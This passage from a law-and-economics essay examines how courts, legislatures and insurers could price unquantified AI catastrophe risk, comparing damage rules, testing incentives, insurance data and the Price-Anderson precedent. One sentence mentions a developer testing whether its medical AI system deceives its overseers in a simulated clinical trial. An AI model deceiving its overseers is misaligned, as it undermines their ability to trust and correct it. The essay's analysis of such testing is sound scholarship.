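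| Refusal to quantify | $0 | $0 | Up to $1 billion, if the court now accepts a number |

Under maxmin expected utility, the developer already pays based on the highest probability the experts accept, so the tests can only reduce what it pays. Even the developer with $3 billion would save $2 billion after a good result, although it would save nothing by halving the risk. Evidence saves the developer money only if it lowers the top of the range. But the rule stops encouraging tests if they might show that the agreed maximum was too low.

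Under equal weights, a good test result saves the developer $4.5 billion and a bad one costs it $0.5 billion, so a developer can expect to save money by testing if it thinks a good result is more than 10% likely. Under proportional regret, a good result saves $68 million and a bad one costs about $3.1 billion, so the developer would have to be about 98% sure of a good result before testing was worthwhile. If the court awards only the harm that the plaintiff can prove, the tests cannot reduce the award and might multiply it by a thousand.

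If a court refuses to quantify a risk because experts cannot support a number, the developer has a reason to keep them from finding one. The developer owes nothing for the danger while nobody has measured it, but if tests show a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, the plaintiff can prove at least $1 billion of expected harm. A court that refused to quantify the risk whatever the evidence would remove this penalty for testing, but the developer would still have no financial reason to test, because the tests would cost money without saving any.

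Testing does not change the average award a developer expects to pay in a Bayesian court if it shares the court's prior. Under the log-uniform prior, the chance of a good result is three in four, and the average award after testing, weighted by the chance of each result, is $1.09 billion, the same as without tests. A developer with private reasons to think its system is safer than the prior implies will expect to pay less if it tests, and so will want to test. The court could therefore treat a refusal to test as some evidence of danger, which would put pressure on the remaining developers to test.

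### Chosen ignorance about toxic products

American law has long rewarded companies for not testing their products for hazards. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) examines lawsuits over illnesses, such as cancer, that appear years after people are exposed to a chemical. The plaintiff has to produce scientific research showing that the product can cause her illness. The manufacturer is much better placed to do that research, but if it does none, the plaintiff usually has no case. If it does test and finds a hazard, it may have created the evidence that ruins it. Wagner calls these two effects "immunity for ignorance" and "penalty for knowledge". Some courts protect a manufacturer that has done thorough research, but not all do, so manufacturers cannot rely on that protection.

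The lack of research on chemicals at the time was consistent with these incentives. According to Wagner, no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. Only about 17% of the notices that manufacturers sent to the government before marketing a new chemical contained any information about its long-term effects. Government laboratories could not fill the gap. They had tested 308 of the 594 substances that agencies had nominated for animal tests of whether they caused cancer, and each substance took six to eight years. These figures don't prove that liability law caused the shortage of research, since tests are expensive and Wagner also blames weak regulation and a lack of demand from customers.

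Wagner distinguishes ignorance that a company could have prevented from ignorance that no experiment could cure. In one of her examples, from the law professor Thomas McGarity, a laboratory that wanted to show with 95% confidence that a dose gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million would have to feed it to three million animals and keep another three million for comparison. Courts held both kinds of ignorance against plaintiffs. The invented case contains both. No test will directly distinguish a risk of 1 in 5 million from a risk of 1 in 10 million, but a developer can easily find out whether its system deceives its overseers in a simulated clinical trial.

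In 1992 Shavell argued that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information about risk, because a company that must pay for whatever harm it does gains by learning how much care to take. Wagner replies that this works only if plaintiffs can prove their case without the company's research. The plaintiff in the invented case can prove her own injury, so Shavell's argument holds for the $20 million in compensation, but it fails for the catastrophe under any rule that requires her to prove its probability.

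She also criticises a popular proposal to make companies pay in proportion to the probability that their product caused an illness. The proposal might give companies more reason to avoid tests, because only a company with no research would be sure to escape liability. Weil's award is also proportional to a probability, so its effect on testing depends on which figure the court uses when nobody has measured that probability. If the court uses the lowest figure, AI developers have the same reason to avoid tests that Wagner describes. Using the highest figure would instead make developers pay more when the risk hasn't been measured, which gives them a reason to measure it.

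Wagner's later *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2023) argues that many corporations have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that informs it. Wagner adds that academics have reconstructed a "playbook" of such strategies in the biomedical field. An earlier article of hers, excerpted in Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public*, says that when the stakes are high, companies also spend money on discrediting public research into their products. An award of $10 billion would raise the stakes, and the maxmin rule encourages a developer to produce evidence that lowers the top of the range, whether that evidence is honest or misleading.

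Courts occasionally refuse to let a defendant benefit from missing evidence. In Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel (1970), which Wagner discusses, a father and son drowned in a hotel pool, and nobody knew how. The hotel had no lifeguard, although a county inspector had told it three times that it was breaking the safety code. The California Supreme Court ruled for the family, probably because the hotel's violation had kept anyone from knowing the cause.

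Wagner would turn this exception into a rule. If a manufacturer had not done minimal testing, perhaps one or two short laboratory studies, courts would presume that its product caused the plaintiff's illness, and the manufacturer would have to rebut that presumption. If it had done minimal testing, the plaintiff would have to prove causation. A manufacturer that tested comprehensively, found little danger and published the results would be immune even if later research showed that the product was harmful. Companies would have five to ten years' notice.

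A court could adapt this to AI by charging an untested system at the top of the range and a minimally tested one at the bottom. In the hypothetical case, the minimum tests would then be worth almost $10 billion to a developer able to pay. The adaptation is harder than the original for three reasons. First, Wagner's presumption concerns whether a product caused an injury that has already happened, whereas a court would use it here to set the probability of one that hasn't. Second, immunity after comprehensive testing is riskier when the remaining danger is a catastrophe. Third, developers can treat the minimum tests as all they need to do. Wagner's reform does not require more research after a worrying first result, which she admits is likely to be seen as a deficiency, and an AI developer with such a result would have a strong reason to stop testing.

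### Accident models with ambiguity

So far we have assumed that the developer calculates its expected liability. People may react to an unknown probability in other ways, and several economists have asked whether that changes the choice between strict liability and negligence. In the standard model, where everyone knows the probability of an accident, both rules lead the injurer to take the right amount of care. Teitelbaum's *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity* (2007) keeps the rest of that model but lets the injurer distrust his own estimate of the probability. Only the injurer can affect the danger in Teitelbaum's model, and Chakravarty and Kelsey extend it to accidents that victims can also help to prevent.

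In both models, the injurer values an option at:

V = δ(1 − α) × (its best outcome) + δα × (its worst outcome) + (1 − δ) × (its expected result)

Here δ measures how much he distrusts his estimate, and α is the weight on the worst case, as in the Hurwicz rule. If δ is 0, he maximises expected value, and if it is 1, he follows the Hurwicz rule.

Under strict liability, he pays for every accident. If π is the true probability and the victim's behaviour makes no difference, he acts as though it were:

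δα + (1 − δ)π

This is higher than π whenever α is higher than π, so he takes too much care. When accidents are rare, even slight pessimism meets that condition. If π is 1 in 10,000, he gives his doubts a weight of only 1%, and α is 0.1, which makes him fairly optimistic, he acts as though the probability were about 1 in 900. In Chakravarty and Kelsey's worked example, care is proportional to this figure, so he would take about eleven times as much care as he should. If α is 0, he takes slightly too little. They point out that excessive care can lead companies to abandon projects that would benefit society.

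Under negligence, an injurer is liable only if his care falls short of the standard the court sets, so once he meets it he can ignore the probability of harm. A pessimist therefore does no more than meet the standard. An optimist usually meets it too, because falling just short would make him liable for the whole loss. In the worked example, with a true probability of 1 in 4, even an injurer with α at 0 meets the standard as long as he gives his own estimate a weight of more than about 6%. The injurer's doubts therefore hardly affect his care under negligence, although they do under strict liability. For this reason, Teitelbaum, like Chakravarty and Kelsey, considers negligence the more robust rule, but he finds that neither rule is generally efficient.

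Negligence works less well for choices that a court can't observe. Chakravarty and Kelsey's example is the quality of the cement in the BP well that blew out in 2010. An injurer who has met the visible standard owes nothing, so he cuts corners elsewhere. They propose combining negligence with a large fine, payable to the victim, when the damage passes a threshold, even if the injurer met the standard. An injurer who dislikes ambiguity gives the fine more weight than its probability warrants and avoids risking it, so nobody has to pay the fine if the court sets it correctly.

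This is a case for punitive damages under uncertainty, but it only partly supports Weil's award. The fine depends on actual damage, and no court could collect it after a large enough catastrophe. Its correct size depends on the injurer's aversion to ambiguity, which a court would find hard to measure. Chakravarty and Kelsey also warn that a large fine may lead the injurer to close the business.

The argument for negligence is weaker when the catastrophe's probability is unknown, because negligence makes the court judge that probability instead of the developer. These models assume that the court has a reliable estimate and uses it to set the standard of care. Chakravarty and Kelsey defend this assumption by saying that a court may have seen many similar accidents, though they concede that there is a case for treating the court as facing ambiguity too. In the invented case, a court could not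 say whether a reasonable developer would have bought the $200 million safeguard, because the threshold of 1 in 25,000 lies inside the range of the experts' estimates.

Franzoni (2015), in *Liability law and uncertainty spreading*, treats the dislike of ambiguity as a reasonable response to doubtful estimates, and so as a cost of accidents that the law should assign to whoever can bear it most easily. He assumes that people estimate probabilities correctly on average and would pay to avoid a wider spread of possible probabilities. He concludes that strict liability is better when victims' harms are independent of one another and victims dislike uncertainty at least as much as the injurer does. He finds negligence better when there are many victims and their harms are correlated.

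For example, a company might expose 1,000 people to a 1% chance each of losing $1 million. The expected loss is $10 million. If the harms are independent, the total will typically differ from that by about $3 million. If they all happen together, there is a 1% chance that the losses total $1 billion. Under strict liability, the company bears the total, so correlation makes its burden much heavier. Under negligence, a careful company leaves the loss with the victims, and correlation makes no difference to any of them because each faces the same risk in both cases.

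Franzoni's result shouldn't carry much weight for AI catastrophes, though it seems to favour negligence because the harm would be about as correlated as possible. His formulas are approximations for small losses, he excludes risks that science cannot yet know, and the victims of an uninsurable catastrophe would bear the loss under any rule. His argument fits ordinary AI accidents better, such as when a flaw in one model injures thousands of its users.

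The ranking of the two rules depends on what is uncertain in the model. *Ambiguous Beliefs on Damages and Civil Liability Theories* (Mondello, 2013) assumes that the injurer is unsure how large a major accident would be. When the court agrees with the regulator, the injurer takes the same level of care under both rules and never reaches the best level.

### Do people fear an ambiguous penalty?

Whether developers would take too much care or too little depends on whether they are pessimists or optimists in the sense of these models. The evidence is inconclusive. Trautmann's review found some ambiguity-seeking for unlikely events and losses, and a catastrophe-scaled award is an unlikely loss. Weisbach reports one comparison from that review in which about 26% of subjects disliked risk but not ambiguity. Chakravarty and Kelsey cite experiments in which ambiguity-seeking was a minority response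 overall but most common for losses and very unlikely events. An ambiguity-seeking developer would underweight the award and, under strict liability, take too little care.

Experiments on penalties suggest the opposite. In *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law* (2004), Tom Baker, Alon Harel and Tamar Kugler kept the average penalty the same and made either its size or its probability uncertain. Subjects were more reluctant to break the rules when they knew less about the penalty. Gregory DeAngelo and Gary Charness reported a similar result in 2012 from a laboratory experiment in which subjects decided whether to speed on an imaginary road at the risk of a fine. Subjects sped less when the expected fine was higher, and also when they did not know which system of enforcement applied.

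These experiments used small sums and penalties that the subjects had a real chance of having to pay. They provide little evidence about a one-off award of billions of dollars, where Trautmann's results suggest that the effect could reverse. They also tested individuals, whereas a company decides through managers, lawyers and a board, who may correct one another's instincts or share the same optimism. A company's shareholders can also lose no more than they invested. The developer with $3 billion ignores any liability above that amount because it cannot pay it, regardless of how its managers feel about ambiguity.

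In surveys in the 1990s, Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that professional underwriters wanted higher premiums for a risk when its probability was ambiguous. If AI developers had to buy insurance, they would therefore pay more for such risks, even if their own managers were optimistic. The higher premiums would encourage safeguards and tests that insurers could verify, but would also keep some useful systems off the market.

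## How predictable each rule's awards would be

A developer deciding whether to release a system, or an insurer pricing coverage for it, has to predict what a court would award after a near-miss. The award depends on which rule the court uses and which figures it puts into the rule. In the invented case, the experts agreed on a range of probabilities, so the award depended only on the choice of rule. In a real lawsuit, the parties could dispute both the rule and the figures.

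Until a legislature or an appeals court chooses a rule, even a developer that knows the range of probabilities could owe anything from nothing to $10 billion for the catastrophe. Under every rule but one, the developer could calculate the award if it could predict the highest and lowest probabilities that the court would accept. The exception is a rule that judges uphold whatever figure a jury picks from the range, as Vermeule would have them do when an agency picks the figure.

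### Which expert dispute decides the award

Suppose the loss in the invented case is still $10 trillion, but the court accepts a highest probability of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, or a lowest probability of 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10 million.

| Rule | Original award | Highest probability ten times higher | Lowest probability ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | $10 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
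| Equal weights on best and worst | $5.0 billion | $50 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Log-uniform prior | $1.09 billion | $8.7 billion | $869 million |
| Hurwicz rule with α = 0.01 | $101 million | $1.0 billion | $100 million |
| Proportional regret | $100 million | $316 million | $32 million |
| Lowest probability in the range | $1 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Refusal to quantify | $0 | $0 | $0 |

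Under maxmin expected utility and equal weights, the important dispute is over the highest credible probability. The log-uniform award also depends mainly on that probability. It rises eightfold when the highest probability rises tenfold, but falls by only a fifth when the lowest falls tenfold.

Under proportional regret, a tenfold change at either end of the probability range changes the award by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. If the court awards only the harm that the plaintiff can prove, the award depends on the testimony of the developer's most reassuring credible witness. Under every rule except refusal, a loss ten times larger makes the award ten times larger.

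Small awards aren't always predictable. In the invented case, the Hurwicz rule with α at 0.01 gives almost the same award as proportional regret. But if the highest probability rises tenfold, the Hurwicz award rises to $1.0 billion, while the proportional-regret award rises only to $316 million.

The highest credible probability is hard to predict because a single witness can change it. Suppose one qualified expert in twenty would testify to a probability of 1 in 100, and the rest would say 1 in 1,000. If the parties chose experts at random, the chance that at least one would give the higher figure would be 19% with four experts and 64% with twenty. But the plaintiff would look for an expert who gives the higher figure, and under maxmin expected utility she needs only one. A court that instead averaged the estimates of nineteen experts who said 1 in 1,000 and one who said 1 in 100 would award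 $14.5 billion.

If the court refuses to quantify the catastrophe, the experts' estimates have no effect. But the developer may still owe ordinary punitive damages, which American courts have also found difficult to predict.

### The *Exxon Valdez* and Holmes's bad man

In March 1989 the supertanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. Its captain, who had been drinking heavily, had left the bridge two minutes before a necessary turn. A jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages, and an appeals court halved the sum. The U.S. Supreme Court reduced it again in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), to $507.5 million, equal to the compensatory damages.

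The Court was troubled by the "stark unpredictability" of punitive awards, though it did not think juries were generally too generous. In a study of state trials that it cited, the median punitive award was 0.62 times the compensation, but a few enormous awards raised the mean ratio to 2.90 and the standard deviation to 13.81. Judges' awards varied less, but still had a standard deviation of 4.54. The Court also cited two Alabama cases with strikingly similar facts and similar compensation, in which one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded nothing.

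Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 of a "bad man" who obeys the law only to avoid its penalties. The Court held that even he should be able to know in advance roughly what he risks, and that people who do similar damage should have a fair chance of suffering similar penalties. Fisher (2009), in *The Exxon Valdez Case and Regularizing Punishment*, also concludes that the perceived unpredictability of punitive awards troubled the Court more than their size.

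The Court doubted that better jury instructions would solve the problem. When federal judges had wide discretion over criminal sentences, they gave similar offenders very different terms, until Congress introduced numerical guidelines. The Court therefore wanted a numerical limit. It rejected a dollar maximum, partly because injuries differ too much and partly because a court cannot revise its figure for inflation until a suitable case arrives. Instead, it chose a ratio, limiting punitive damages to the amount of the compensation.

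This limit would cap the developer's punitive damages in the invented case at $20 million, but it does not bind state courts. The Supreme Court based it on maritime law, which federal judges make themselves, rather than on the Due Process Clause. A law-review comment also called *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* argues that courts should not extend the limit beyond maritime cases. The Court confined the limit to conduct without malice or a desire for gain, and recognised that higher awards may be justified when the economic harm is modest or the wrong is hard to detect. A plaintiff injured in a near-miss could argue that her $20 million loss is modest compared with the danger the near-miss revealed.

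The Court also said that a wide spread of awards might even be desirable if juries were adjusting penalties to deter different kinds of conduct while treating similar cases alike. Weil wants developers to pay more for more dangerous systems, which would be a good reason for awards to vary. But suppose two almost identical systems cause almost identical injuries, and only one plaintiff finds an expert who will testify to a probability of 1 in 100. Under maxmin expected utility, the developer facing that expert would owe $100 billion and the other would owe $10 billion. The Court would probably object to that difference even if it accepted the principle behind Weil's award.

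### Trout's criticism and his alternative

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates of catastrophic risk to be "ad hoc, high variance" and to omit much of the available information. He also doubts that punitive damages for a related risk would show developers clearly what to fix, and thinks they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

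Weil is not concerned about errors in individual awards as long as juries do not err systematically in one direction. That is reasonable for a developer that can pay in full, because high and low awards average out. But the developer with $3 billion cannot pay more than that, so variation in awards can weaken its incentive to adopt safeguards. If every jury awarded $5 billion, it would always pay $3 billion, and a safeguard that halved every award would save it $500 million. If half the juries awarded $1 billion and half awarded $9 billion, it would pay $2 billion on average, and the same safeguard would save it an average of $250 million. Variation can occasionally strengthen the incentive. If every jury awarded $10 billion, the safeguard would save this developer nothing, but if half awarded $2 billion and half awarded $18 billion, it would save $500 million on average.

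Trout's criticism is strongest where juries fail to reward care. Under equal weights, the $200 million safeguard saves a solvent developer $2.5 billion if every jury takes it into account. If only one jury in twenty did, the expected saving would be $125 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer would not buy it.

Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort. Anyone training an AI model above a certain size would have to join a programme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on the risk of disasters too large for private insurance. A government agency would estimate how much harm each type of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. The fee scale would stay fixed until the next survey, perhaps for a year, so developers would know the fee before they started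 training.

To encourage honest answers, Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives her own estimate and predicts how the others will answer. She earns more if her estimate is more common than the group predicted. In theory, she does best by answering honestly if she expects most of the others to do the same. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests making the rewards very large or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. He would also fine respondents who collude and have independent experts make up most of the panel. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

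A fee based on a government survey of experts would give much better notice than a lawsuit could, but even honest estimates may be wrong. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert's probability of human extinction from AI was eight times the median superforecaster's, so the fee would depend heavily on whom the government surveyed. An expert whose honest answer is a range would also have to convert it to a form the survey accepts.

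Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Unless the government also adjusted the fee for each developer, two models with the same adjusted computing power would incur the same fee even if one was much safer. He proposes spending part of the revenue on safety research, with the government adding the most money to projects that many developers supported. For disasters that the government would not survive, the fee would work as a tax, since nobody would be left to pay a claim.

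In reply to other critics who raised some of the same points, Weil has said he thinks a tax on AI risk would be difficult to set because the amount that a developer's decision adds to the risk is harder to measure than the effect of a ton of carbon dioxide. A jury faces much the same difficulty. Weil also says that in arguing for liability he is not arguing for judge-made law. If a legislature announced the rules in advance, developers would know the rule but still could not predict N, the expected uninsurable harm, as long as juries estimated it case by case.

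### What insurers charge for an unknown probability

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which would replace an unpredictable award with a premium they could budget for. But insurers would then have to predict the award, and they can charge much more when the probability is ambiguous.

In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (1993), Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros asked American underwriters to price cover for an underground chemical tank with a 1% chance of a leak costing $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000.

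| What the underwriters knew | Average premium |
|---|---|
| Probability and loss both known | $17,500 |
| Probability known, loss uncertain | $24,400 |
| Probability ambiguous, loss known | $27,000 |
| Probability ambiguous, loss uncertain | $32,300 |

Ambiguity about the probability therefore raised the premium by 54%. In a related survey, actuaries priced a warranty on 100,000 computers, each with a 1% chance of needing a $100 repair. If the computers would fail independently, ambiguity raised the median premium from about $1.05 to $2 per computer. If they would all fail together, ambiguity raised it from about $1.22 to $11.11. An AI catastrophe would resemble the second case, because one flaw in a widely used model could cause all the losses at once.

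These respondents were pricing hypothetical policies, and only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version of the warranty question. Even when the researchers told them that experts disagreed, they also had a best estimate of 1% to adjust, which insurers in the invented case would not have.

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 American insurers to price cover against fire, flood and hurricane damage that would cost $100,000 per house. In one version, two advisers agreed that the annual probability was 1%. In another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and in the third, one said 0.5% and the other 2%. Compared with the first version, average one-year premiums were 25% higher when the advisers agreed on a range and 30% higher when they disagreed. The difference between premiums in the second and third versions was not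 statistically significant overall.

Cabantous and colleagues attribute the higher premiums to ambiguity aversion, but simple averaging could explain much of the increase. They chose 1% as the known probability because it is the geometric midpoint of 0.5% and 2%, but the arithmetic average is 1.25%, which is 25% higher. They tried to correct for averaging by subtracting an expected loss of $1,125, but 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250, so the correction was too small. Median premiums rose much more, by between 50% and 92.5%, which averaging alone doesn't explain.

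According to Dietz and Walker (2016), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, insurers do not seem to have a standard formula for these extra charges and may often rely on rough calculations. Dietz and Walker propose a formula that resembles the Hurwicz rule. An insurer would take the highest and lowest estimates of its probability of ruin, give the highest a weight of α and the lowest a weight of 1 − α, and hold enough capital to keep the weighted average below a set limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5%, and the estimates for its present capital are 0.2% and 1%. With α at 0.25, the average is 0.4%, so the insurer has enough capital. With α at 0.5, it is 0.6%, so the insurer must hold more capital and charge higher premiums to pay for it.

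Some insurers would refuse to offer cover. Kunreuther and colleagues also interviewed reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. Reinsurers said they would probably offer cover at a higher price if experts disagreed about a probability, but they tended to refuse at any price if they doubted the quality of the information or suspected that someone was withholding something important. AI developers know much more about their systems than insurers do, so a developer that wanted cover would probably have to let outsiders test its systems.

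### The AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest applies to bodily injury and property damage as well as to harms such as defamation. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses". The medical system in the invented case would probably fit this definition.

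In the same round of changes, the office offered insurers an exclusion for punitive damages, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). A developer whose policy contained the exclusion would have to pay a catastrophe-scaled punitive award itself, even if the policy covered the plaintiff's injury.

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. AIG, by contrast, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no plans to do so, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. The law firm Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) points out that many traditional policies still cover losses involving AI.

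The largest developers have a different problem, because nobody sells enough cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, a leading reinsurer, offers a policy that covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A law requiring each of them to carry $10 billion would therefore keep their systems off the market unless they could set aside the money themselves or the government supplied the cover.

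The shortage also makes awards under Weil's formula harder to predict, because they would depend on the insurance market as well as on the system. Weil would let a defendant raise the threshold for uninsurable harm by showing that it can buy more coverage. If insurers reduce their limits, smaller and more likely disasters count towards N. A $5 billion disaster with a probability of 1 in 100 would add $50 million if it were above the threshold.

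### Fixing the figures in advance

A legislature could avoid much of this uncertainty by setting the figures once for all cases. It could also adjust them for inflation and revise them when necessary, which the U.S. Supreme Court described as advantages a legislature has over a court.

The law would have to fix the range of probabilities, α and the loss to make the award fully predictable, and fixing only some of them would leave large disputes. If the law set α at 0.25, the award in the invented case would be $2.5 billion, but it would rise to $25 billion if a witness raised the highest probability tenfold. If the law set the range but not α, the parties could still argue for anything from $1 million to $10 billion.

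Suppose it assigned all medical AI systems a range of 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000, with α at 0.25 and a loss of $10 trillion. Developers would pay $257.5 million for each near-miss. A developer whose system had a true risk of 1 in 1 million would pay $247.5 million too much, and one whose system had a true risk of 1 in 10,000 would pay $742.5 million too little. Like a fixed statutory sum, this would reward developers for a safeguard only if the safeguard made near-misses rarer.

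A schedule could restore some of the incentive. For example, the law might charge $1 billion for an untested system, $600 million for one that independent evaluators had tested, and $300 million for a tested system with an approved monitor. If the $200 million safeguard were an approved monitor, a developer with a tested system could cut its charge by $300 million by adding it. But a developer that invented a better safeguard would save nothing until an agency approved it. Weil similarly thinks regulation is good at enforcing established precautions but poor at encouraging companies to find new ones.

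Fixing the figures in a statute also means that any error in them applies to every case. If a schedule is ten times too low, every developer pays too little until the legislature corrects it, whereas different juries make different mistakes, some of which cancel out across many cases. The parties would still argue about the highest credible probability, but they would do so before a legislature or agency, as happened with worst-case analysis in the 1980s.

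### How Price-Anderson fixed its sums

Congress faced a similar choice in 1957, when private companies would not build nuclear power stations without protection from liability. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident might cause $7 billion of property damage, but did not establish how likely it was. *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, a 1992 study by Hogarth and Kunreuther, attributes the resulting liability arrangement partly to ambiguity about the risk, and makes the same point about flood insurance.

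Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators had to buy the $60 million of cover that private insurers were then willing to sell. The government added $500 million, and the Act capped liability for an accident at the total of $560 million, which was 8% of the estimated worst-case damage. Congress took the $60 million from the insurance market and chose the $500 million itself, without calculating either from the probability of an accident.

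People living near two planned power stations challenged the cap, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). The Court admitted that any ceiling based on such unknowns would be arbitrary in a sense, but held that it was still constitutional. A legislature that fixed the award for an AI near-miss could cite this reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because the AI award would make companies pay for harm that never happened, while the nuclear cap limited what they paid for harm they had caused.

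Price-Anderson gave operators clear notice of what they might owe but little reason to be careful. The government charged each plant a fee for its indemnity, equal to the plant's maximum power output times a fixed rate. Trout points out that an operator could reduce this fee only by designing a less powerful plant. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's indemnity with the operators' shared fund. The maximum contribution per reactor, originally $5 million and now about $158 million, is the same whether the reactor is run well or badly.

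Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI. He argues that limiting nuclear plant owners' liability does less harm because regulators know how to make the plants safe, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. He objects to capping liability and passing the remaining risk to the public. This objection applies less to a schedule that adds a charge for near-misses and leaves the developer liable for all the harm it causes.

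A schedule for AI would also need revising more often than one for nuclear plants. Forecasters in 2022 underestimated how quickly AI would improve, so figures based on their forecasts could have been out of date within three years. Frequent revisions give developers less notice of what they might owe, but the law could apply the schedule in force on the day a developer released its system. The developer would then know what a near-miss would cost, though it might rush the release to avoid a higher charge.
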